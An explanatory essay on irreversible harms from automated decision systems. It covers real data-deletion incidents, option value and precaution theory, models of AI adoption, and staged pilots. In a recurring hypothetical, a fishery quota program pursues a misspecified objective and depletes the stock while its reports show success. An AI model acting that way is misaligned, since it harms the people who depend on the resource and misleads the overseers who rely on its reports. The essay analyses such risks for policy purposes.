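# Irreversible harms from misaligned automated decision systems: critical infrastructure, the economy and ecosystems

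## What counts as an irreversible harm from an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that selects or carries out actions with consequences. These systems trade securities, set catch quotas, change other software and advise the people who run power grids. Some of the damage they do is easy to repair, and some is permanent. An irreversible harm, in the strict sense, is a loss that no later action can undo. Economists, lawyers, engineers and AI safety researchers disagree about how much weight to give irreversibility in deciding whether to use a system.

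In less than two days in December 2021, a backup program on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 research groups. Kyoto University reported in *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) that four of those groups could not recover their files from backups. The program made the same mistake with every group's files, but the other ten groups could recover theirs because an intact copy existed somewhere the deletion had not reached. Engineers use the word rollback for restoring an earlier recorded state after a mistaken action. Rollback works only if the mistake spared the record of that state, so nobody can tell from the action alone whether it is reversible.

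### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

*Lineage Entries*, by Winters, Cavello and Richardson, compares three of the several legal definitions of "automated decision system". A United States bill of 2019 covered computational processes that make decisions affecting consumers or help people make them. Its 2022 successor covered any computation whose result serves as a basis for a decision, but exempted passive infrastructure such as data storage. A California privacy rule that became final in September 2025 covers only technology that processes personal information and replaces, or nearly replaces, human decision-making. These texts are meant to protect people from unfair decisions about loans, jobs and housing, and they are too narrow for irreversible harm. The Kyoto program, for example, made no decisions about consumers. Cavello also notes that the word "decision" may need to be reconsidered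 now that AI agents, which use tools and work through complex tasks with little or no human oversight, carry out whole sequences of actions for a user. The wide sense of the term covers everything from a fixed trading rule to such an agent.

Misalignment means that a system pursues an objective that differs from what its designers or users want. For example, a program that sets a fishery's quota to maximise the catch over five years could do so by running down the stock. The owners wanted a fishery that would last, but the objective they wrote did not include that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The depleted stock is a side effect, which is a change that a system makes to the world while pursuing an objective that does not mention it.

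The Kyoto deletion resulted from a malfunction rather than a wrong objective. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had rewritten part of a script to make it easier to read, and installed the new version while the old one was still running. According to the company's letter of apology, translated by the technology news site The Stack, the computer loaded the new version in the middle of the job. That left some variables undefined, and a command meant to delete old log files deleted the researchers' files instead.

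In misuse, the harmful purpose comes from a person. If an intruder orders a grid-control agent to disconnect a city, for example, the agent may carry out the order exactly.

Loose definitions blur the differences between these cases. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended, which would include the fishery program too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI risks by seven dimensions, two of which distinguish the cases more clearly. One is whether anybody intended the harm. The other is competence, since a system can succeed at something people do not want or fail at something they do want. The Kyoto script failed at a harmless task. The fishery program and the intruder's agent both succeeded at harmful tasks, but somebody intended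 the harm only in the intruder's case.

The loss of a fish stock is the same whatever caused it, but the cause affects the chances of repair. Engineers could stop the Kyoto script and fix its bug. The fishery program has no such bug, and its reports always show that it met its target, so people are likely to notice the problem late. If the owners restock the water without changing the program's objective, the program will empty it again.

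### Two conceptions of irreversibility

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) with deliberately trivial examples. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nothing can later supply the oil on the original dates. If an act is described narrowly enough, including its date, nothing can reverse it. On that reading, the ten Kyoto groups with good backups also suffered an irreversible harm, since they lost working time. A definition that puts them in the same category as the other four groups is too broad to help with decisions.

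Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversibility have one of two ideas in mind. One comes from environmental economics and concerns flexibility. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority that must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting, without yet knowing what each choice is worth. If the authority preserves the forest, it can still allow cutting later, but if it allows cutting now, better information will come too late to help. Preservation therefore has a value beyond the recreation the forest provides, because it keeps the decision open while the authority learns. Sunstein calls this option value. A more exact name is quasi-option value, which is the extra value of postponing an irreversible choice that comes from what people will learn in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to sunk costs, such as money a firm has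 spent on advertising and cannot get back.

The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that have no substitute. People who mourn an extinct species mean that it was unique and that neither money nor another species could replace it, as well as that the loss was large. Sunstein points out that such things are still not infinitely valuable. People trade them off all the time, and will pay only so much to save a beach or visit a friend.

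A harm can be irreversible under one conception but not the other. A firm that has built a data centre in the wrong place cannot recover the money, but another data centre would serve it just as well. Whether the four Kyoto groups could replace what they lost depends on what the files held, and The Stack could not establish which departments had lost their work. A group could rerun a simulation to replace its output, at some expense, but it could not repeat measurements of something that happened only once.

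Neither conception settles a decision alone. For Sunstein, a loss must be serious as well as permanent to justify special precautions, so losing a wisdom tooth does not qualify. Both options in a choice may also carry irreversible losses. Using less coal, for example, can mean using more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Flexibility is also sometimes undesirable, since people adopt constitutions to limit their own future choices. Sunstein builds a precautionary principle for irreversible harms on these ideas, and *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the two conceptions to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

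Many harms fall between damage that a backup repairs in an afternoon and damage that nothing can repair. Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a continuum, where the useful question is what restoration would cost and how long it would take. A harm is practically irreversible when people could reverse it in principle, but only at a cost or over a time that those affected cannot bear. His example is greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for centuries and are therefore permanent for most purposes.

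A second deletion shows that whether a harm is reversible in practice depends heavily on how long recovery takes. In May 2024 an automatic process at Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) attributes the deletion to a parameter that Google operators had left blank the year before, which set the cloud to expire after twelve months. Backups survived, and staff at both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore full operations. If the same work had taken three years, an engineer could still have called the data recoverable, but a pensioner might reasonably have disagreed. Practical irreversibility is a loose enough notion that anyone who doesn't want to pay for a large repair can claim it, so such a claim should state the cost, the time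 and who has to bear them.

### From a failure to a permanent loss

Arguments about lasting harm from AI often start with a failure that really happened and end with a loss that might be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks such arguments into steps. Anyone claiming permanent harm has to show an initiating failure, a consequential effect in the real world, the spread of that effect, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure of recovery. The paper is about human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future, but the same steps apply to smaller losses.

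The imaginary fishery shows why each link needs its own evidence. A test of the software could reveal that its objective ignores the size of the stock. Whether the quotas have any effect depends on whether a ministry adopts them unread. Whether the harm spreads depends on how many other fisheries bought the same program and on what else eats the fish. Somebody might notice and lower the quota in time. If nobody does, biologists would need to determine whether the stock would grow back after fishing stopped. Even a perfect demonstration of the software fault would not answer these later questions, because each link has its own barriers and requires different knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about infrastructure research, arguing that models of interdependent networks support the claim that failures can propagate, which is much weaker than the claim that society could never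 recover.

The sequence is an illustration, and real cases can skip steps. The Kyoto deletion never spread beyond one file system, but four groups lost data that could not be restored from backups. The steps may also share causes. If repair crews and emergency managers rely on the same telephone network, intervention and recovery can fail together, and multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would understate the chance that both fail.

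For the last link Sienicki and Sienicki offer some simple bookkeeping. Let C be a catastrophe of a specified kind that comes about through AI, and E a permanent loss of one of the three kinds they consider. Let Q be the probability of avoiding every such loss, given that the catastrophe has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The equation is an accounting identity, presented without numerical estimates. It helps expose a common mistake, which is to judge recoverability without considering how often catastrophes occur. Suppose that ten of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe and one of those ten ends in permanent loss, so Q is 0.9. A safeguard then prevents eight of the recoverable catastrophes. Two remain, one of them permanent, so Q falls to 0.5 even though there are eight fewer catastrophes and the chance of permanent loss is unchanged. The last term of the equation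 covers permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe, for instance when people gradually hand over authority and eventually cannot take it back.

A long delay in recovery does not by itself show that a harm is irreversible. If a fish stock has not recovered in ten years, Sienicki and Sienicki would have an assessor report only that. Calling the loss irreversible also requires explaining what blocks every realistic route to recovery. Recovery does not have to recreate the old arrangement in detail, so long as it restores the functions that mattered.

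This standard is demanding, perhaps too much so for someone who has to decide in advance, because the most direct evidence that recovery fails is a failed recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this general problem as an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who act before the evidence is strong may write useless rules, and those who wait may allow serious harm. The chain shows which evidence is missing, but how much of it a decision-maker should require is a separate judgement that should depend on the size of the possible loss.

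Four further terms describe how harm spreads and why it may persist. In a cascade, a failure spreads because each failed part overloads or disables others. For example, a power cut can disable the telephones that repair crews need to coordinate. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share a flaw, as when ten banks run the same faulty model. Barriers between parts can stop a cascade but not a common-mode failure, because the flaw is already present on both sides. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system keeps changing on its own until it reaches a different state. Hysteresis means that removing the cause of a change does not restore the earlier state. A lake that fertiliser has turned murky can stay murky after farmers cut the runoff back to its old level, though a larger effort may still clear it.

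### Three views of deployment

People can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about what to do with a new system. Some would keep automated systems from making irreversible choices until more is known, because delay preserves the choice. Others would deploy early. They hold that many harms show up only in practice, so learning by deployment (finding out about a system's harms by using it) is unavoidable and should happen while mistakes are small. They also argue that waiting causes irreversible losses of its own, such as the oil that arrives five years late.

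A third group sees the danger in gradual dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off but still be unable to do without it, because nobody has maintained a workable alternative. Delegation alone does not cause this dependence, since people may keep the skills and fallback systems they need to stop using the automated one.

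Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether automated systems already take irreversible actions that nobody wanted, or whether rollback nearly always works. Another is whether power grids, economies and ecosystems recover from shocks of the size such actions could cause. A good record of recovery would favour early deployment, and a bad one would favour waiting, at least in the domains where it was bad. Neither record would settle the worry about dependence, which is about whether deployment rules can ensure that people can still withdraw a system once they rely on it.

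## The case for waiting until more is known

Delaying a new system can be justified even if the system would do more good than harm on average, because waiting keeps the decision open. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to calculate the value of keeping a decision open. They were writing about wild land, but the same calculation applies to a program that runs a power grid or a fishery.

### Quasi-option value in two periods

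Arrow and Fisher published their redwood model in 1974, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restated both in Hanemann's clearer notation. An authority owns a tract of wild land and decides in each of two periods, the present and the future, whether to develop it. B₁(1) is the first-period benefit of developing the land, and B₁(0) is the benefit of preserving it. The second-period benefits, B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ), also depend on θ, which stands for whatever nobody knows yet, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses.

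The result depends on three assumptions: development is irreversible, the second-period benefits are uncertain, and the authority learns θ by the start of the second period whether or not it has developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann single out the last assumption as very important. They defend it for wild land by arguing that people learn what a plant is worth by studying it, not by bulldozing its habitat. They also assume that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the authority chooses between developing all of the land and developing none of it.

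If the authority develops at once, its expected total is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Later information makes no difference here, because there is nothing left to decide. If the authority preserves the land but expects to learn nothing, it will pick whichever use looks better on average:

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If it preserves the land and does learn θ, it can pick the better use in each case:

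V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Quasi-option value is the difference in value between the two ways of waiting, V̂(0) − V*(0). It is never negative, because an authority that knows θ can always ignore that knowledge and do what looked best on average. Jensen's inequality states this formally. Quasi-option value is zero if the same use is best whatever θ turns out to be. It does not depend on risk aversion.

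Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a partly hypothetical case, a mountain area in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the area would lead to a useful new crop, and a nine-in-ten chance that developing it would pay. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so the authority should develop the land only if doing so would bring at least that much more than preservation in the first period. An analyst who ignored the prospect of learning would recommend development for any first-period gain.

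### A worked example

An automated controller, such as one that sets a fishery's quotas, can take the place of the forest in this example. The controller earns 10 in the first period. In the second, it earns 20 with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 its objective turns out to be wrong and it loses 60. Not using the controller earns nothing, and future earnings and losses are not discounted.

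| Choice | Period one | Period two (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 | 14 |
| Wait, learn, deploy only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 16 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy now, withdraw in time if harmful | 10 | 16 | 26 |

Deploying now is profitable on average, but waiting is better by 2. An owner who learns while waiting avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 60. Avoiding that risk is worth 12, the quasi-option value (16 − 4). Waiting forgoes the 10 that the controller would have earned in the first period.

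Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that quasi-option value is the same quantity as the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment. The two differ in this example. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is what an owner gains from the right to postpone, which here is only 16 − 14 = 2, because an owner without that right would deploy at once rather than wait blindly. But Fisher is right that, on either measure, postponement has value only because the owner learns in the meantime.

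If operators could withdraw the controller before it did any damage, deploying now would be worth 26 and waiting would be worth 10 less. Most real systems lie between permanent and perfectly withdrawable. Let η be the chance that withdrawal fails. Deploying now is then worth 26 − 12η, and waiting is better only if η exceeds five in six. That threshold is high, but it falls quickly as the possible loss grows. If the controller could lose 600 instead of 60, deploying now would be worth 26 − 120η, and waiting would be better once η exceeded one in twelve.

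Waiting must also reveal enough about which controllers are harmful. Suppose a test detects a share s of harmful controllers and never flags a safe one as harmful. With the original loss of 60, waiting is worth 4 + 12s, so it beats immediate deployment only if the test detects more than five in six harmful controllers. Anyone who argues for delay therefore needs to explain what people will learn during it, and how.

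### Adoption across a whole economy

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology's productivity grows faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". They have misuse in mind, though the algebra would be the same for misaligned systems. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity. Each of these sectors then tries to switch back, but fails with probability η.

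Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random at a rate λ per year. As years pass without a disaster, the probability μ that one lies ahead falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40.

Let N and O be the productivity of the new and old technologies, g and h their growth rates, and r the rate at which society discounts the future. Let δ be a sector's yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N. In the case where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

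N − O > μλη × [O/(r − h) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The bracket is a trapped sector's loss: it gives up the old technology's output for good and suffers damage beyond what the new technology produces. The factor in front of the bracket is the chance per year that a disaster happens and traps the sector.

Optimal adoption is gradual because a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others. As years pass without a disaster, the estimated risk falls and the new technology becomes increasingly more productive than the old one, so adoption becomes worthwhile first in the least dangerous sectors and last in the most dangerous. If all sectors switched at once and a disaster followed, many could not return to the old technology. The working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a numerical illustration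 in which the old technology grows by 2% a year, the damage from a disaster ranges from one to five times output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. The length of these delays deserves only limited weight, because the 20% starting probability of disaster is double the median answer that AI experts gave in a survey about existential risk, and the 50% chance of being unable to switch back is an assumption.

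#### Faster growth, slower adoption

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster, because damage rises with productivity. And when output is growing almost as fast as society discounts it, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it.

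The claim is about the later part of the process. Under the rule above, with the same figures, the first sector switches after about 9 years with the faster technology and after about 18 with the slower one. Sectors therefore start switching to the faster technology earlier, although they finish later.

The finding that faster growth calls for slower adoption is also the most fragile of the main results. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that it reverses when the damage is a fixed size and does not grow with productivity, or in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Whether an automated decision system's damage grows with its productivity depends on the kind of harm. A better trading program may be able to lose more money, but a fishery program can destroy a fish stock only once, however capable it becomes. Adoption should still be gradual when sectors also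 differ in how well the technology suits them and in how likely they are to get stuck with it, but how its pace changes over time is less certain. In the main model, adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates. If sectors differ in how much they gain and not in how much harm they risk, learning tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later.

#### Why firms move too fast

A firm that decides for itself uses the same rule but replaces δ with the damage it will suffer itself. That is usually smaller, so the firm switches earlier than society would want. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, with the sectors that ought to wait longest going first. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on each sector could correct both problems if it equalled the expected damage that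 the firm leaves out of its calculation.

#### What depends on irreversibility

Nearly all of this depends on η being above zero. If every sector could switch back at once, the right side of the rule would be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive, even if a disaster was likely. The corrective tax would also be zero. Firms would no longer adopt too early, provided that their own share of the damage was large enough to make them switch back. (Otherwise they would keep using a harmful system they could abandon, which is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.) The size of η also matters. With the new technology growing at 2.6%, the rule would give full adoption in about 40 years if one sector in two got stuck, but in about 15 years if one in twenty did. Making automated systems easier to withdraw therefore weakens the economic case for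 delaying them.

The model also makes the assumption about learning that Fisher and Hanemann flagged, which is that society learns as time passes, at the same speed whether no sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption partly for simplicity and partly because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the conclusion tends to reverse if regulators learn mainly from use.

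### Sunstein's principle

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases his advice to regulators on option value. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

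How to buy the option depends on the problem. For climate change, it means acting early. Sunstein cites Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest emissions cuts now would make it cheaper to slow or stop warming later. For a new automated controller, the regulator usually buys the option by leaving the old arrangement in place, and the premium is whatever the new controller would have earned.

There is a limit to the premium regulators should pay. In the fishery example, they should give up no more than 12 in the first period. Sunstein offers no formula for real cases, and adds that the cost may fall on the people least able to afford it.

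One of his legal examples concerns choices that become hard to reverse before any physical damage has happened. Federal agencies in the United States must study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that a court could be justified in halting a project if the agency had skipped the study, because administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly complete project than one they have just begun. Without a halt, a late study may change nothing, whatever it finds. A ministry that has rebuilt its licensing around a new quota program might be equally reluctant to hear that the program has a flaw.

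Sunstein proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. He gave political as well as economic reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophic event, and politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but won't bring benefits until the distant future.

### The ruin argument

Sunstein's regulator still weighs costs against benefits. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that this weighing is a mistake for one class of harms, which they call ruin. The term comes from the mathematics of gambling, where a gambler who has lost everything cannot keep betting, however good the next bet would have been. For a society, ruin means systemic and irreversible destruction, up to the extinction of humanity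 or of all life.

Their first argument is that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated, even if a risk of one in ten thousand looks reasonable each time. With a constant risk p, the probability of ruin after n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this is about 63% after 10,000 exposures and more than 99% after 50,000. Software can make that many decisions in a day, so if each carried even a tiny independent risk of ruin, the overall probability would rise very fast.

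The second argument is based on the size of the harm, which Taleb and colleagues measure as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. If ruin lasts for ever, the harm is infinite, and any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. Whoever proposes an action that could cause ruin must therefore show with near-certainty that it is safe. Doubts about the scientific models strengthen the case for caution, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely.

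"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)", a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, applies its principle only to harms that can spread through a whole system. This is its answer to the objection that nobody could ever cross a road under such a principle, since a pedestrian's death does not spread to other pedestrians. The paper also excludes small-scale nuclear power, because an accident does local damage that engineers can estimate, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. It includes genetically modified crops because they can breed with wild plants and spread beyond recall. The crop example is contentious, but the test is useful for automated systems. The principle would not cover a controller used in one regional grid. It might apply if most of the world's grids used that controller and a flaw could disable them all at once, though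 someone would still have to show that the damage would be permanent.

Both arguments are weaker than they look. The first holds only if the risk of each exposure stays roughly constant. If the first exposure carried a risk of one in ten thousand and engineers learned enough from each one to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed one in five thousand, however many exposures followed. The second doesn't help in choosing between two options that both carry some chance of ruin, because both then have an infinite expected loss. A decision-maker would still have to compare the chances of ruin. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation. But that record is little help in choosing between two new technologies.

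The ruin argument is also in some tension with quasi-option value, although people often use them together. Waiting has quasi-option value only if someone can find out what the system will do before deploying it. Taleb and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for complex systems, because experiments cannot reproduce every real-world condition and proof of ruin arrives too late to be useful. If they are right, waiting will not produce the knowledge needed to justify deployment. In practice, they recommend a less absolute approach, with barriers that stop failures from spreading so that people can experiment locally and learn from mistakes that stay small.

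### When the precaution is irreversible too

Sunstein himself raises the main objection to the principle, which is that a precaution can bring irreversible losses of its own, if only because nobody can recover the money spent on it. American courts have faced the same problem. Some appeals courts once presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that a judge should normally forbid it, but they made an exception where the ban itself would do irreparable harm. For instance, they would not close a logging road if doing so would keep crews from removing diseased trees and the infection could then spread through national forests.

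In the fishery example, waiting was better by only 2, so a small loss during the delay may be enough to change the answer. Suppose the old way of setting quotas would destroy a spawning ground worth 3 during that time. Waiting is then worth 13, which is 1 less than deploying the controller at once, so the owner should deploy it despite the one-in-five chance of losing 60.

One version of the objection comes from supporters of genetically modified crops, who say that people will go hungry without them. Taleb and colleagues reply, rather abruptly, that hunger comes mostly from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that taking a risk of ruin to escape it is like playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. This reply works only if the risk really is one of ruin and there are other ways to feed people.

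Those who favour waiting have a better answer if they use Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility and compare the losses from delay and deployment in kind as well as in size. If delay would lose a year's earnings and deployment could lose a species of fish, the case for waiting is the stronger one. It loses this advantage when delay would also cause an irreplaceable loss, such as deaths in accidents that the system could have prevented.

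### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

The economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that the prospect of learning does not always count in favour of keeping a choice open, although it does in the models discussed so far. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), they consider a substance that people enjoy using in each of two periods and that may prove toxic. The damage depends on the total amount used, some of which may have broken down by the second period. Before the second period, scientists learn more about how toxic the substance is. The economists ask whether people who expect this news should use less of the substance in the first period than people who expect none.

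Expecting to learn more has two opposing effects on how cautious people are now. They can cut back later if the news is bad, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now that may prove pointless. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act". But they will also use more later if the news is good, so the risk they face later is larger as seen from today, and they may want to prepare for it by holding back now.

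Which effect is larger depends on two measures of people's attitudes to risk. Let v be the utility that people get from consumption in the second period. Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. The expectation of better science justifies more caution today only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For people whose relative risk aversion is a constant γ, that holds only when γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues describe such conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible". The comparison is basically the same if earlier use cannot be undone.

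Cutting down Arrow and Fisher's forest removes an option, whereas using the substance adds to a stock of possible harm, and people can still respond by using less of it later. Some automated systems are like the forest, because their owners make one large commitment. Others are more like the substance. A program that sets fishing quotas slightly too high does a little more damage each season, and the ministry can compensate with lower quotas once biologists report a problem. Here, expecting better data next year may be a reason to keep using the program this year, as long as the fish stock is well above the level below which it could not recover.

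Gollier and Treich's survey of this literature, *Precautionary principle*, lists three effects that can support early precaution: irreversibility, the prudent response to future risk, and aversion to ambiguity (a dislike of not knowing the probabilities). They also warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to protect domestic producers from competition. Similarly, the maker of an old control system could always call for another test of a rival's system.

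## The case for deploying early and learning from use

The arguments for waiting mostly assume that people can learn about a system without using it. If the fishery's owner can find out whether the controller is faulty only by running it, waiting is worth 4 and deploying at once is worth 14. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes a similar view of AI in general. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risks are real but that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn".

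### Whether information depends on use

The theory of quasi-option value has a weak point when information can come only from development, and economists found it long before anyone applied the theory to AI. Ten years after Arrow and Fisher's redwood model, Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, considered an authority that can get the information it needs only by developing some of the land. Miller and Lad made the same point independently. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast.

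Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this dependent learning and conceded that it strengthens the case for some development. They rejected Freeman's further claim that quasi-option value could be negative, because they thought he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. In the original fishery example, quasi-option value is 12, but the net benefit of waiting is 2 and would be negative if the controller earned a little more in the first period.

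They argued that the practical importance of dependent learning depends on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development it takes. They thought the oil example was unrepresentative. An oil company is unsure what development will earn, whereas disputes over wild land are usually about what development will destroy, which biologists can study while the land is intact. In their published reply, *Quasi-option value* (1987), they described their original result as "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. In a later review, also called *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), Graham-Tomasi accepts that dependent learning undermines the result but adds that people often learn more by conserving a resource than by using it up.

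Engineers can learn some things about an automated system before deploying it, but may learn others only from use. For example, they can read the objective of a program that sets fishing quotas and run the program on a simulated fish stock without risking a real one. However, they may not discover how skippers respond to the program's quotas until it starts setting them.

### Gans's model of adoption

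Gans models AI adoption when learning about a system depends on using it. A planner chooses what share x of the economy will use a new system in the first of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. The system is harmful with probability μ, in which case each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the system is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more confident that the system is safe.

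Let β be the weight that the planner gives to the second period. If the planner can withdraw the system, and would otherwise keep using it, the chance of learning adds

βμ(d − b)x

to the value of adoption, because a planner who discovers the harm avoids a net loss of d − b. This gain rises with x, so learning is a reason to adopt faster. It can even justify adopting a system that is expected to do more harm than good at first. The planner should adopt fully if μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own sums.) If b is 1, d is 4 and both periods count equally, the system breaks even in a single period when μ is 25%, but it is worth trying whenever μ is below 40%.

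If adoption is permanent, the gain from learning becomes

βμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

because a planner who discovers the harm can spare only the share that has not yet adopted. With very low adoption the planner learns almost nothing, and with very high adoption there is almost nothing left to save. A planner who expects benefits and damage to balance exactly should start at half scale.

The table compares adoption in the first period with the level a planner would choose if they expected to learn nothing. Optimists here are planners who expect the system to do more good than harm on average.

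| Source of learning | Reversible adoption | Permanent adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Laboratory study | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about where information comes from. Gans thinks laboratory study works when laboratory conditions resemble those in use, as they often do for drugs and building materials, but is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. According to Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, researchers can hardly assess misinformation, disruption to education or the replacement of workers before a system is on the market.

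The model has a single planner, but in reality a country can learn from harms that appear abroad, which gives each country a reason to let others go first. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning.

### How much use is enough

An owner can deploy a system partially instead of waiting or deploying it fully. Suppose the fishery's owner lets the controller set quotas for one-tenth of the fishery, with a tenth of the gain and loss of full deployment, and cannot later withdraw the controller from that part.

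| Choice when only use reveals a fault | Period one | Period two (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then deploy blindly | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Deploy fully now | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Pilot that reveals any fault | 1 | 16 − 1.2 = 14.8 | 15.8 |
| Pilot that reveals nothing | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A pilot that is certain to reveal a fault is the best choice. The owner earns 1 at first, then extends the controller to the whole fishery if it is sound. If it is faulty, the owner loses 6 instead of 60, so the expected loss from a fault is 1.2. A smaller pilot would be even better, since one that covers a share f of the fishery is worth 16 − 2f. Freeman's model includes a similar assumption, that any development at all reveals the answer.

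But some faults appear only at full scale. A controller might direct a few boats sensibly but send every boat to the same spawning ground once the whole fleet follows it. In that case the pilot is worth only 5, because the owner has given up most of the first period's earnings and still has to scale up without knowing whether the controller has the fault.

If q is the chance that the pilot exposes a faulty controller, the one-tenth pilot is worth 5 + 10.8q, which is more than the value of immediate deployment only if q exceeds five in six. In Gans's model, q would equal the share of the fishery in the pilot, so a one-tenth pilot would be worth about 6. The best pilot would cover about 92% of the fishery and be worth barely more than full deployment. Small pilots are therefore a good idea only when a small amount of use reveals far more than its proportional share of the problems.

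When the possible loss is larger, a pilot must detect faults even more reliably. If a faulty controller could lose 600, nobody should deploy the controller blindly, and waiting would earn nothing. A one-tenth pilot that always exposed a fault would still be worth 5, so learning from use could make the controller worthwhile even though waiting alone would not. But the pilot would be worth running only if it caught more than about 95% of faulty controllers.

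### Sandboxes and staged commitment

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that regulators require pilots for the riskier systems. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm to everyone or must test it on a limited group of users (a "regulatory sandbox"). After a test, the regulator either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

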